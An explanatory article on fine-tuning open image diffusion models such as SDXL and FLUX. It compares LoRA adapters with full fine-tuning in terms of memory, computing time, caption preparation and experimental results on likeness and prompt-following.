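# LoRA and full fine-tuning of image diffusion models: computing costs, data work and who can afford each

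## How image diffusion models are trained and altered

An image diffusion model is a neural network that produces pictures by removing noise, usually guided by a written prompt. Anyone can download versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX, three well-known model families. A download contains the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, in two main ways. A full fine-tune may change every weight in the image-generating network and produces a complete new model. A LoRA adapter is a small file of changes applied on top of the published weights, which stay the same. The two methods require very different amounts of hardware, money and work on the training images, which affects who can alter a model after its release.

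### Learning to remove noise

Training needs pictures with descriptions. For each picture, the training program picks a noise level *t* at random, mixes in that much random noise, and feeds the result to the network together with *t* and the description. The network outputs an estimate of the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it really added and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work from which Stable Diffusion grew, write the quantity to minimise in essentially this form:

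L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy picture, c the encoded description, and ε_θ the network with weights θ. E stands for the average over pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise.

To make a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it. The network's estimates aren't accurate enough to do this in a single step, so the program removes a little noise, runs the network on what is left, and repeats this, often a few dozen times.

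Newer models use a variant named flow matching. *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k*, by the developer of bigASP, a large full fine-tune of SDXL, reduces it to two changes in the recipe. First, training mixes picture and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, so that t = 0 gives the clean picture x₀ and t = 1 gives pure noise ε. Second, the network predicts the difference ε − x₀, which is the direction from picture to noise, and sampling follows that direction backwards.

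The straight line does not seem to be better by itself. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, ranks 61 variants of the objective, each trained on two datasets. The plain straight-line version had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older noise-predicting recipe at 2.88. Drawing more of the training examples from the middle noise levels, where the prediction is hardest, moved the straight line to first place, at 1.54. The choice matters less for someone who trains an existing model further, because the loss is a squared error in both cases and the methods of alteration described below work with either.

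### The parts of a model

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) gives the standard division of what people loosely call "the model" into three networks. A text encoder, which is a language model that someone else trained earlier, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. An autoencoder converts pixels into a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and back. The denoising network sits between them and does the work described in the previous paragraphs, operating only on latents.

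The compression saves computing. Rombach and colleagues point out that the strongest diffusion models of the time, which worked directly on pixels, took between 150 and 1,000 days to train on a single graphics card from that period, and that much of this computing went into detail no viewer would notice. An autoencoder removes that detail first, and its developer has to train it only once. In FLUX.1, the autoencoder turns a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture into a 128 × 128 grid with 16 numbers at each position, which reduces about 3.1 million numbers to 262,144, or one twelfth.

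Fine-tuning usually changes the denoising network, which comes in two designs. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and SDXL use a U-Net, built mainly from convolutional layers, which combine each position in the image with its neighbours on grids that get coarser and then finer. The encoded prompt enters through cross-attention layers throughout the network. Since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, developers have mostly used diffusion transformers. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026) links this shift to better scaling and image quality. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and processes image and text tokens together in a long stack of similar blocks.

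Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, published no technical description of FLUX.1, so outsiders know its design from the released code. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) analyzes that code step by step. Each token in FLUX.1 is a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 4,096 image tokens.

Models have grown larger as their design has changed. The table's figures for Stable Diffusion and SDXL come from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), and those for FLUX.1 come from *NanoFLUX* (2026), a study of how to shrink that model. The figures for the small version of FLUX.2 come from *EagleDepth* (2026), which reuses it to estimate distances in photographs, and those for Z-Image come from *Z-Image* (2025), by Alibaba's Z-Image Team, which made the model.

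| Model | Denoising network | Its parameters | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 860 million | CLIP |
| SDXL | U-Net | 2.6 billion | two CLIP-type encoders, 817 million together |
| FLUX.1 | diffusion transformer | about 12 billion | T5 (5 billion) and CLIP (120 million) |
| Z-Image | diffusion transformer | 6.15 billion | Qwen3-4B |
| FLUX.2, small version | diffusion transformer | about 4 billion | Qwen3-4B |

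Some open models are much larger. The Z-Image Team lists Qwen-Image at 20 billion parameters, the large version of FLUX.2 at 32 billion and Hunyuan-Image-3.0 at 80 billion, and gives these sizes as a reason for building a smaller model.

### Full fine-tuning and DreamBooth

Full fine-tuning continues the original training with new pictures and descriptions. The trainer loads the released weights and updates all, or nearly all, of the denoising network's weights using the same kind of loss. The autoencoder normally stays fixed, and the text encoder often does too, as it did in the bigASP run. The result is a checkpoint, a file that is as large as the original and works without it.

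A trainer can even change the original training objective. SDXL has a known defect in that its training images never quite reach pure noise, although generation starts from pure noise, so the first steps run on a kind of input that was missing from the network's training. bigASP's developer blames this for misshapen bodies and for SDXL's inability to produce a properly dark night scene, and fixed it by switching to flow matching and retraining the whole U-Net on 13 million images.

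*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model to draw one particular subject, such as a dog, vase or backpack, from three to five snapshots. For a dog, it labels every snapshot "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with almost no prior meaning to the model, and trains on these pairs until the string stands for that animal. Training all layers gave the most faithful likenesses, so DreamBooth is full fine-tuning on a tiny dataset.

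Training on such a small dataset also causes what Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Because the word "dog" appears in every label, the model gradually loses its ability to draw other dogs. To counter this, they have the original model generate up to about a thousand pictures of "a dog" in advance. They then add a second copy of the loss, called the prior-preservation loss, which trains the model on these pictures alongside the snapshots.

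The word "DreamBooth" is now used more broadly than it was at first. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA* notes that the recipe also works with adapters, and many model pages now use the term "DreamBooth LoRA". In that term, "DreamBooth" refers to the pictures and labels used in training, and "LoRA" refers to which weights the training changed.

### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, began as a method for language models. *LoRA*, a 2021 Microsoft paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues, introduced it as a way to specialise GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, without storing a full new set for every task. In 2022 the programmer Simo Ryu adapted the method to Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains widely used training software, credits Ryu in its documentation, under the user name cloneofsimo, with being the first to try this.

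Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns the vector entering a layer into the vector leaving it. Call one such matrix W. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW can be anything at all. LoRA insists that the change be a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The trainer picks the rank, *r*, in advance. The constant α scales the product BA. Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W frozen. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

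A square matrix in FLUX.1 with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs holds 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 3,072 × 16 weights in each of its two matrices, A and B, for a total of 98,304, or about 1% of the original. The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, and at rank 1,536 it has as many weights as the original matrix. *EagleDepth* uses rank 256 on the small FLUX.2, whose blocks have the same width, so its adapter for a matrix of this shape has one sixth as many weights as the matrix itself.

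LoRA's drawback is that it limits how a layer can change. A rank-16 adapter responds to only 16 combinations of the layer's 3,072 inputs, and everything it adds to the output is a blend of 16 fixed patterns. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model seldom needs more than a low-rank change. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough in matrices whose full rank is 12,288, but this evidence covers only language tasks. For images, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* that a fairly large rank becomes necessary when the dataset is big or when its pictures look very unlike the base model's training data. Controlled experiments are still needed to test this.

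The trainer also decides which layers get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention layers. Much of a U-Net's computation happens in convolutions, so Yeh and colleagues extended the method to convolutional layers in LyCORIS, their open-source library of LoRA variants. Frozen weights still take up memory, because the whole base model has to be loaded and run for each training picture. LoRA saves memory mainly by removing the record-keeping for weights that no longer change.

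### Merging, scaling and moving adapters

Because LoRA's change is added to the base weights, one can merge it after training by computing W + (α/r)BA once and saving the result. The merged checkpoint runs exactly as fast as the base model, and subtracting (α/r)BA restores the base weights. A merged checkpoint is as large as a full fine-tune and loads the same way, so one cannot tell from file size alone which kind of training produced it.

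A user can also keep the adapter separate and adjust its strength with a multiplier λ, so that W' = W + λΔW. The notes to Ryu's code, *Low-rank Adaptation for Fast Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, show a drawing style that fades in as the multiplier goes from 0 to 1. They use the letter α for this multiplier, not for the constant in the formula above, and describe the setting 1 as equal to "the fully fine-tuned model", which can only mean the adapter at full strength. Several adapters, say one for a character and one for a style, can be combined by adding their changes, each with its own multiplier. Changes can be added whenever their shapes match, but good pictures aren't guaranteed, since two changes trained separately may pull the same layer in conflicting directions.

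Full fine-tunes can be blended too. The Z-Image Team trained several versions of their model from one starting point, each with a different strength, and released a weighted average of them.

An adapter cannot generate images on its own and needs a compatible base model. A typical page from 2026, mariosesan, in *Flux.2 [Klein] DreamBooth LoRA*, has the user load Black Forest Labs' four-billion-parameter base model first and the adapter second. An adapter trained for FLUX.1 would not carry over to the small FLUX.2, although both use vectors of 3,072 numbers. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image followed by 38 with shared weights, as *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) records, whereas the small FLUX.2 has five of the first kind and 20 of the second. Most of the adapter's matrices would have no matching block, and the rest would change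 weights from a different training run, with unpredictable effects.

Yeh and colleagues point out that a weight change can be applied to a base model other than the one it came from. This works between models that descend from a common ancestor, such as two full fine-tunes of SDXL. Whether it works depends on the network that the adapter modifies. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained a text-encoder adapter on the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it kept working in the larger version and in a FLUX.1 model, both of which use the same encoder.

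### Tags, captions and trigger words

Every training picture needs a text description, and the kind of description used in training affects which kind of prompt works afterwards. Suppose the picture is a drawing of a red-haired girl in a yellow raincoat, seen from the side, alone under an umbrella.

The description might be written in tags, which are short standard labels: *1girl, solo, red hair, raincoat, umbrella, rain, from side, upper body*. Many anime-style models use tags from Danbooru, an image board whose users label pictures in great detail. One collection described in *TIPO* (2024) covers the site up to image number 7,349,999. Some tags have to be learned. "Cowboy shot", for example, means a figure framed from about mid-thigh up. It is one of the composition tags that *Lens* (2026) instructs its prompt-rewriting model to preserve.

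A caption for the same picture might read: *A drawing of a girl with red hair and a yellow raincoat, shown in profile as she stands alone under an umbrella in the rain.* A sentence can specify who is holding what and where things are, which a list of tags does not. Developers can use both. The Z-Image Team built a captioning model that writes five texts for each picture: a long, a medium and a short caption, a set of tags, and an imitation of the incomplete prompts that users type.

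Now suppose the picture is one of twenty drawings of this girl, and the aim is an adapter that can draw her in any setting. The text might then be: *sks girl, raincoat, umbrella, rain, from side, upper body*. The nonsense syllable "sks" is the trigger word, used to call her up in later prompts, and "girl" is the class word that ties her to what the base model can already draw. Yeh and colleagues prepared their training texts in this way, generating tags automatically and removing those for traits that belong to the subject itself. The reasoning is that a feature named in the text can become linked to its own word, so the trigger has to account for the features left out. "Red hair" is therefore removed to make it part of the girl, while "raincoat" stays so that later prompts can show her without one.

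Good trigger words are hard to find. Ruiz and colleagues tried ordinary words such as "unique" and found that training first had to undo the word's existing meaning. Random strings like "xxy5syt00" did little better, because the text encoder may split them into single letters, which also carry strong associations. They settled on rare entries of three characters or fewer from the encoder's vocabulary. Ryu's examples used "sks" for styles, and mariosesan's adapter still uses the prompt "a photo of sks dog".

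## Memory and computing time, worked out from the parameters

LoRA and full fine-tuning can use the same captions and trigger words, but they put different loads on the hardware. Most of that difference follows from how many weights the network has and how many of them the training changes.

### Sixteen bytes for each trained weight

During training, the graphics card's memory (VRAM) has to hold the model's weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations. Each trained weight has a gradient, a number that shows how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer state is the set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight it updates. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the program reuses to compute the gradients.

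AdamW, the usual training algorithm, keeps two averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Most training programs run it in mixed precision, where the network computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimizer with 32-bit numbers. The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because a single step of fine-tuning changes most weights by a tiny fraction, and a 16-bit number with two or three significant digits would often round the change away.

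*ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to split training across many cards, adds this up in bytes per trained weight:

2 (weights) + 2 (gradients) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average square) = 16

Yang and Wen (2026) use the same sum in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*. *ChunkFT* (2026) gives 18 bytes per parameter because it counts gradients as 32-bit values.

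SDXL's U-Net has 2.6 billion weights, so a full fine-tune needs about 42 GB of memory before activations. FLUX.1, with 12 billion, needs 192 GB. The RTX 5090, the consumer card with the most memory in 2025, has 32 GB.

In an adapter run, the frozen weights need no gradients, averages or 32-bit copy, so they take 2 bytes each. Only the adapter's weights take the full 16 bytes. QLoRA shrinks the frozen part further by storing each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, and unpacking it whenever the network computes with it. The table assumes an adapter with 1% as many weights as the network.

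| Memory before activations | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 42 GB | 192 GB |
| Adapter, 16-bit base | 5.2 + 0.4 = 5.6 GB | 24 + 1.9 = 25.9 GB |
| Adapter, 4-bit base | 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.7 GB | 6 + 1.9 = 7.9 GB |

Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes a real run of this kind, which taught FLUX.1 the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha. The rank-4 adapter had 4,669,440 weights against 11.9 billion in the network, so it accounted for only about 75 MB of memory. Peak memory was about 26 GB with a 16-bit base and 9 GB with a 4-bit base. The 17 GB difference is close to the 18 GB calculated from the base weights alone. The text encoders and the autoencoder used no memory during training, because the program had run every caption and picture through them beforehand and saved the results. A full fine-tune can do the same if it leaves those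 networks unchanged.

Hugging Face estimates that a full fine-tune of FLUX.1 needs about 120 GB of memory. That is ten bytes per weight, which suggests that the estimate assumes lower precision for some of the values held in memory.

### What LoRA does not save

To compute the gradient for an adapter in the first block of a network, the program has to carry the error back from the output through every later block, frozen or not, so it needs activations from the whole network. In Yang and Wen's formula, activation memory grows with the number of layers, their width, the number of tokens per example and the number of examples processed together, but does not depend on the number of trained weights.

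Activations can take up far more memory than anything else in training. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) measured LoRA training on a language model with seven billion weights. Gradients and optimizer state together took less than 1 GB, but total memory use reached 64 GB in some configurations.

LoRA saves even less computing than memory. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of language models, counts the multiplications for a square weight matrix W with N rows and N columns. For each token, full fine-tuning performs three operations of N² multiplications each:

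1. The forward pass multiplies the input by W.
2. The backward pass multiplies the error by the transpose of W, which sends the error on to the layer before.
3. The backward pass combines the error with the input to get the gradient for W.

LoRA can skip the third operation because W doesn't change. It still needs the first two, plus 6Nr multiplications for the small matrices A and B, where r is the rank. The total is 2N² + 6Nr multiplications, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. For a matrix in FLUX.1 with N = 3,072 and r = 16, LoRA needs 68% as many multiplications.

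This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which involve no weights and take the same amount of computing under both methods. Image models process thousands of tokens at once, so the saving in computing is probably somewhat less than a third. By contrast, in the table above, LoRA cuts memory to between one seventh and one twenty-fourth of what full fine-tuning needs, not counting activations.

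### The calculation against measured runs

In *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what takes up memory when FLUX.1 and SANA learn a subject from a few photographs. SANA is a small diffusion transformer with about 1.6 billion weights. The figures are in GiB (1 GiB is 1.07 GB).

| Run | Weights | Optimizer state | Gradients and activations | Total |
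|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, full | 22.17 | 22.52 | 24.27 | 68.96 |
| FLUX.1, LoRA (rank 128) | 22.84 | 1.34 | 11.82 | 35.99 |
| SANA, full | 2.99 | 5.98 | 15.72 | 24.69 |
| SANA, LoRA (rank 512) | 3.50 | 1.03 | 3.83 | 8.35 |

The weights take up 22.2 GiB, as calculated from 11.9 billion weights at 2 bytes each. But full fine-tuning of FLUX.1 used only 69 GiB in total, much less than the 177 GiB calculated at 16 bytes per weight.

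Most of the gap is in the optimizer state. The standard budget allows 12 bytes per weight for the two averages and the 32-bit copy. The full FLUX.1 run used about 2 bytes, which is consistent with a version of AdamW that stores each average in 8 bits and keeps no 32-bit copy. SANA's 4 bytes are consistent with two 16-bit averages. With another 2 bytes each for weights and gradients, the full FLUX.1 run needed about 6 bytes per trained weight. The method of calculation still works, but the standard total of 16 bytes applies to one particular choice of precision. At the lower precision, full fine-tuning of FLUX.1 took less than twice as much memory as LoRA, whereas the standard budget gives a ratio of about seven.

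The ratio is that small partly because the two FLUX.1 runs seem to have handled activations differently. Subtracting 2 bytes per trained weight for gradients leaves about 11 GiB of activations in the adapter run and 2 GiB in the full run. The full run probably used gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them later.

Park and colleagues count 19.85 trillion operations in one forward pass through FLUX.1. A LoRA iteration took 41.67 trillion, or 2.1 forward passes, in line with the derivation above. A full fine-tuning iteration took 158.77 trillion, or eight forward passes, although the derivation gives three. Recomputing the activations adds a fourth pass. The full run also used DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss, which adds a second picture to each iteration and so doubles the four passes to eight. LoRA therefore took about a quarter of the computing per iteration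 in these runs, but it needs 70% when both methods use one picture per iteration and no recomputation.

### Ways to fit training into less memory

Gradient checkpointing is the most common technique for reducing activation memory. The program keeps only some activations from the forward pass and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Yang and Wen put the added computing at about 30% and the reduction in activation memory at over 80%. In Park and colleagues' tests on SANA, it reduced the memory used in an adapter run from 8.35 to 5.66 GiB, with almost no change in the scores for likeness and for following the prompt.

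Checkpointing adds roughly one forward pass of work, which takes full fine-tuning from three passes to four and LoRA from two to three. This narrows LoRA's computing advantage, since training an adapter then takes about three quarters of the work of a full fine-tune, up from two thirds.

*Low-memory optimizers.* An 8-bit version of AdamW stores its averages in 8 bits instead of 32, which Hugging Face says can cut optimizer memory by about 75%. For a full fine-tune of FLUX.1, this would shrink the two averages from 96 GB to 24 GB. *FlashOptim* (2026) compresses both the averages and the 32-bit copy of the weights. In its tests, this cut peak memory, including activations, by 36% with no practical slowdown in the optimizer's steps. Adafactor replaces the full table of squared-gradient averages for each matrix with one summary per row and one per column.

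Training programs normally compute the gradients for all weights before updating any of them, so all the gradients must be in memory at once. A *fused update* changes each group of weights as soon as its gradient is ready, then discards the gradient. sd-scripts, a widely used set of training programs for image models, offers this for SDXL. According to its *update README for fused optimizer*, a full fine-tune then fits in about 17 GB at batch size 1, even with 32-bit weights, which alone take 10.4 GB. The results are the same as without fusing.

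When it was introduced, the option worked only with Adafactor, and it slows training on cards that have memory to spare. It also rules out gradient accumulation, which means adding up gradients over several small batches before changing the weights, because the program no longer keeps the gradients long enough. A related option divides the weights into four to ten groups, each with its own optimizer. It works with most optimizers but still rules out accumulation.

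A program can also train one part of the network at a time, so that only that part needs gradients and optimizer state. *ChunkFT* needs 2 + 16/K bytes per weight when the weights are divided into K equal parts. For FLUX.1 with K = 10, that is about 43 GB. A larger K reduces the total, but never below the 24 GB that the 16-bit weights take up.

A computer's main memory (RAM) is cheaper and larger than VRAM, so a program can keep part of the model in RAM and copy each block to the card when it is needed. Yang and Wen built a system for language models that does this with the weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations. On a PC with a 24 GB card and 256 GB of RAM, it trains models of up to 24 billion weights at over 95% of the card's peak performance.

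That speed depends on giving the card enough work to keep it busy during the copying. With a 14-billion-weight model and 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, the card took 170 milliseconds for one layer's backward pass. Moving the gradients out and updating the weights took 197 milliseconds, so the card was idle for part of that time. With 32 texts, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds and the transfer and update took 220, so the card stayed busy. For a 1024 × 1024 picture, FLUX.1 uses 4,096 image tokens plus up to 512 for the text, far fewer than the 16,384 tokens in the smaller batch. By this estimate, a card training FLUX.1 on one picture at a time would be idle for most of the backward pass.

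*Sharding across cards.* ZeRO divides training memory among N cards in three stages. The first stage divides the optimizer state and the 32-bit copy of the weights, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the 16-bit weights. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the memory per card as 2 + 14/N bytes per weight at the second stage and 16/N at the third. On eight cards, FLUX.1 would need 66 GB per card at the first stage, 45 GB at the second and 24 GB at the third, plus memory for activations.

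The earlier stages are faster. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) notes that the first stage requires no more communication between cards than ordinary multi-card training. Sharding does not reduce the total computing, and eight cards running for an hour still use eight GPU-hours.

These techniques work for adapters too, but most of them reduce the memory used by gradients and optimizer state, which is already small in an adapter run. The frozen weights and activations take up the most memory, and Park and colleagues designed DiT-BlockSkip to reduce both. It calculates in advance what the first and last blocks of the network contribute, removes those blocks from GPU memory, and trains adapters only in the middle blocks, on images reduced to 256 × 256. With half the blocks skipped, an adapter run on FLUX.1 needed 10.42 GiB instead of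 35.99, and a score for likeness to the subject fell from 0.732 to 0.696. On SANA, memory fell by 63%, but the time for 100 iterations fell only from 56 seconds to 42.

### Full fine-tuning of FLUX.1 on a small card

Some users report that these techniques let full fine-tuning of FLUX.1 fit in the memory of an ordinary gaming card. *Huge FLUX LoRA vs Fine Tuning / DreamBooth Experiments Completed*, a post about tests with a graphical interface to sd-scripts, reports a minimum of 6 GB, with no loss of quality compared with a 48 GB setup.

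The sd-scripts documentation partly supports this. It recommends 24 GB or more for the tool's FLUX.1 full fine-tuning program. The program can swap a chosen number of blocks to system memory, 18 in the documentation's example, and has an experimental option for block-by-block fused updates. So a 24 GB consumer card is enough, with an eighth of the textbook 192 GB. The documentation has no figure as low as 6 GB, though swapping more blocks would bring memory use closer to that.

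Swapping moves weights without altering them, so a 6 GB run could well give the same result as a 48 GB run. But 48 GB is far below 192 GB, and even below what the 6 bytes per weight measured by Park and colleagues would require. The 48 GB setup must already rely on fused updates or a reduced optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show what a full-precision AdamW run would have produced.

People who write the software have not settled that question. In *Amazing Flux FFT quality on a 5090*, araleza proposed an addition to sd-scripts that runs AdamW on a 32 GB card by keeping its averages in system memory. During development, araleza changed those averages from 16 bits to 24. The proposal is still open and has no reviews.

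Saving memory this way slows training. In user timings from 2024, a full fine-tuning step on FLUX.1 took 6.28 seconds with 27.5 GB in use, 14.12 seconds with 23.1 GB and 39 seconds with 15.5 GB. A LoRA step took 4.85 seconds in the first two cases and 6.05 in the third. With enough memory, LoRA took 77% as long as full fine-tuning, close to the three quarters calculated above. On the smallest setup, full fine-tuning took more than six times as long as LoRA. sd-scripts has since made swapping faster, so the slowdown should be smaller today.

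ComfyUI Wiki's *Fizgig v5 Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a program, released in August 2026, that combines several of these techniques to fully fine-tune Krea 2, an image model with 12.9 billion weights, on a 16 GB card. The program keeps the frozen part of the network on the card in 4 bits and trains one slice at a time. A 16-bit master copy of about 24 GB stays in ordinary memory, so the computer realistically needs at least 48 GB of RAM. Measured peak memory use on the card was 8.4 to 11.0 GB. This agrees with the arithmetic, since 12.9 billion weights at half a byte each take about 6.5 GB, and the active slice and the activations take the rest.

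Each pass through the pictures trains only one slice of the model, and training the whole model once typically takes four passes. Each weight therefore trains on only about a quarter of the pictures the card processes, whereas ordinary full fine-tuning trains every weight on all of them. The developer labels the feature experimental. Even with it, the program can train only adapters on a 12 GB card.

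### From pictures to GPU-hours

Memory determines which cards can run a training job at all. The bill depends on how long the job runs:

GPU-hours = samples seen ÷ samples per GPU-hour

"Samples seen" is the number of training images processed, counting repeats. Training an adapter for 2,000 steps at batch size 4 takes 8,000 samples. bigASP v2.5, the full fine-tune of SDXL described earlier, took 150 million, or 18,750 times as many.

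The other number, samples per GPU-hour, depends on the network, the picture size and the card. Training Hugging Face's Mucha adapter for 700 steps took 41 minutes on an RTX 4090. Each step combined gradients from four pictures, so the run processed 2,800 pictures, or about 4,100 per GPU-hour at 512 × 768 pixels. The same run takes around four hours on a T4, which Google Colab offers for free, or about 700 pictures per GPU-hour.

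The table below uses the RTX 4090's rate to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training. It covers FLUX.1 on a hypothetical card with the same speed and enough memory for either method. Because the adapter run used gradient checkpointing, a full fine-tune should take about a third longer per picture.

| Pictures seen | Adapter | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 GPU-hours | 2.6 GPU-hours |
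| 150 million | 36,600 GPU-hours | 48,800 GPU-hours |

The gap between the cheapest and the most expensive case is a factor of 25,000. The method accounts for a factor of 1.33 and the amount of training for the remaining 18,750. An adapter trained on 150 million pictures would keep a single card busy for about four years. (The actual bigASP run was on SDXL, which is much smaller than FLUX.1, so these hours are not an estimate of its cost.)

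Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training*, the company's guide for its smaller models, gives one to three hours for training an adapter on a consumer card and "days to weeks" for a full fine-tune. On suitable hardware, the difference in work per picture is too small to explain that gap. The figures make sense if people who choose full fine-tuning also train on far more pictures.

Park and colleagues trained both full fine-tuning and LoRA for 500 iterations on four to six photographs of each subject, using an A100, a data-centre card. A full fine-tune of that length is a short job for anyone who can rent such a card. The choice of method matters more on a small card that has to swap blocks, where a step of full fine-tuning took more than six times as long as a LoRA step in the 2024 timings. At 39 seconds per picture, full fine-tuning on 8,000 pictures would take about 87 hours on the small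 card.

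## Experiments comparing what LoRA and full fine-tuning learn and forget

On a large enough card, a short full fine-tune costs only a little more than training a LoRA adapter. In experiments on image models with up to 16,000 training examples, LoRA usually did as well as full fine-tuning or better, although the outcome can depend on a single training setting. Research on language models suggests that full fine-tuning does better on much larger datasets but often causes more forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the base model had before further training.

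### A subject from four to six photographs

Park and colleagues, who measured the memory use of FLUX.1 and SANA, also compared the pictures each method produced. They trained each model on 30 subjects, using four to six photographs per subject. They then had each trained version generate pictures of its subject from 25 prompts, such as "on the beach" or "in a chef outfit", with four random starts per prompt. This gave 3,000 pictures for each method on each base model.

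Two of the three scores in the table measure how closely the generated picture resembles the subject. An image-recognition network, either DINO or CLIP, turns the picture and a real photograph of the subject into vectors, and the score is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. The third score uses CLIP to compare the picture with the prompt.

| Run | Likeness (DINO) | Likeness (CLIP) | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
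|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, full (DreamBooth) | 0.713 | 0.812 | 0.307 |
| FLUX.1, LoRA | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.317 |
| SANA, full (DreamBooth) | 0.627 | 0.761 | 0.329 |
| SANA, LoRA | 0.737 | 0.811 | 0.325 |

On FLUX.1, LoRA scored slightly higher on all three measures. Its lead in DINO likeness was 0.019, close to the 0.016 that an adapter lost when Park and colleagues shrank the training photographs from 512 to 256 pixels. On SANA, LoRA's lead in likeness was much larger, at 0.11, but full fine-tuning followed prompts slightly better.

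The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain part of these gaps. Thinking Machines tuned it separately for each method on 14 language models and found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. Park and colleagues used the same rate for both methods on SANA, and a rate only twice as high for LoRA on FLUX.1. If the tenfold ratio also holds for image models, at least one method in each comparison was trained at a rate well away from its best.

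The full fine-tunes also trained partly on DreamBooth's prior-preservation pictures, while the adapter runs apparently did not, judging by their operation counts. The adapters were not especially small either; the rank-512 adapter on SANA had about 17% as many weights as the network. Park and colleagues left full fine-tuning out of their tests on a second set of subjects because of its lower scores, so their comparison covers only these 30 subjects.

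### How the learning rate changes the ranking

When Yeh and colleagues varied the learning rate, full fine-tuning moved from last place to first on one measure and from first to last on another. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now old, on 1,706 pictures of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and art styles. Scenes and toys had 4 to 12 pictures per class, and the other categories had 45 to 200.

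Yeh and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and two LoRA variants in 26 configurations. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds and saved each run at three points, which gave 234 trained versions. Each version generated 14,900 pictures.

The LoRA variants LoHa and LoKr can reach a higher rank than LoRA with the same number of weights. LoHa multiplies two low-rank weight changes entry by entry. Two changes of rank 4 can give a combined rank of up to 16, whereas a LoRA adapter with the same number of weights has rank 8. LoKr combines a small matrix with a larger one so that their ranks multiply.

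Yeh and colleagues judged the pictures by four criteria:

- Fidelity is likeness to the subject or style in the training pictures.
- Controllability is how well the pictures match the prompt.
- Diversity is how much pictures from the same prompt differ from one another.
- Preservation is how much of the base model's own behaviour survives, in this case its way of rendering styles that a prompt asks for.

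Their summary ranks the methods from 1 to 5, and 5 is the best.

| Method | Fidelity | Controllability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, higher rate | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| LoKr | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Full, lower rate | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At the higher rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning gave the best likenesses and the least varied pictures. At the lower rate, 10⁻⁶, it gave the worst likenesses but came first on the other two criteria.

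Most of this pattern comes from one trade-off. Training for longer usually improves likeness but weakens controllability, diversity and preservation. Raising the learning rate or giving an adapter more weights has much the same effect. Comparing two methods at one setting each therefore partly measures how far each run had traded those other qualities for likeness. In the table, LoRA falls between the two versions of full fine-tuning on fidelity and diversity.

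The trade-off doesn't explain everything, because full fine-tuning at the higher rate beat LoRA on both fidelity and controllability and lost only on diversity. This is the best evidence for full fine-tuning in the small-scale image experiments described here, but it is weak. Yeh and colleagues call the ranking tentative and report frequent exceptions, and the fidelity advantage came from prompts that repeated the training descriptions. With new prompts, the same fully fine-tuned models produced images that matched the text well but looked less like the subject.

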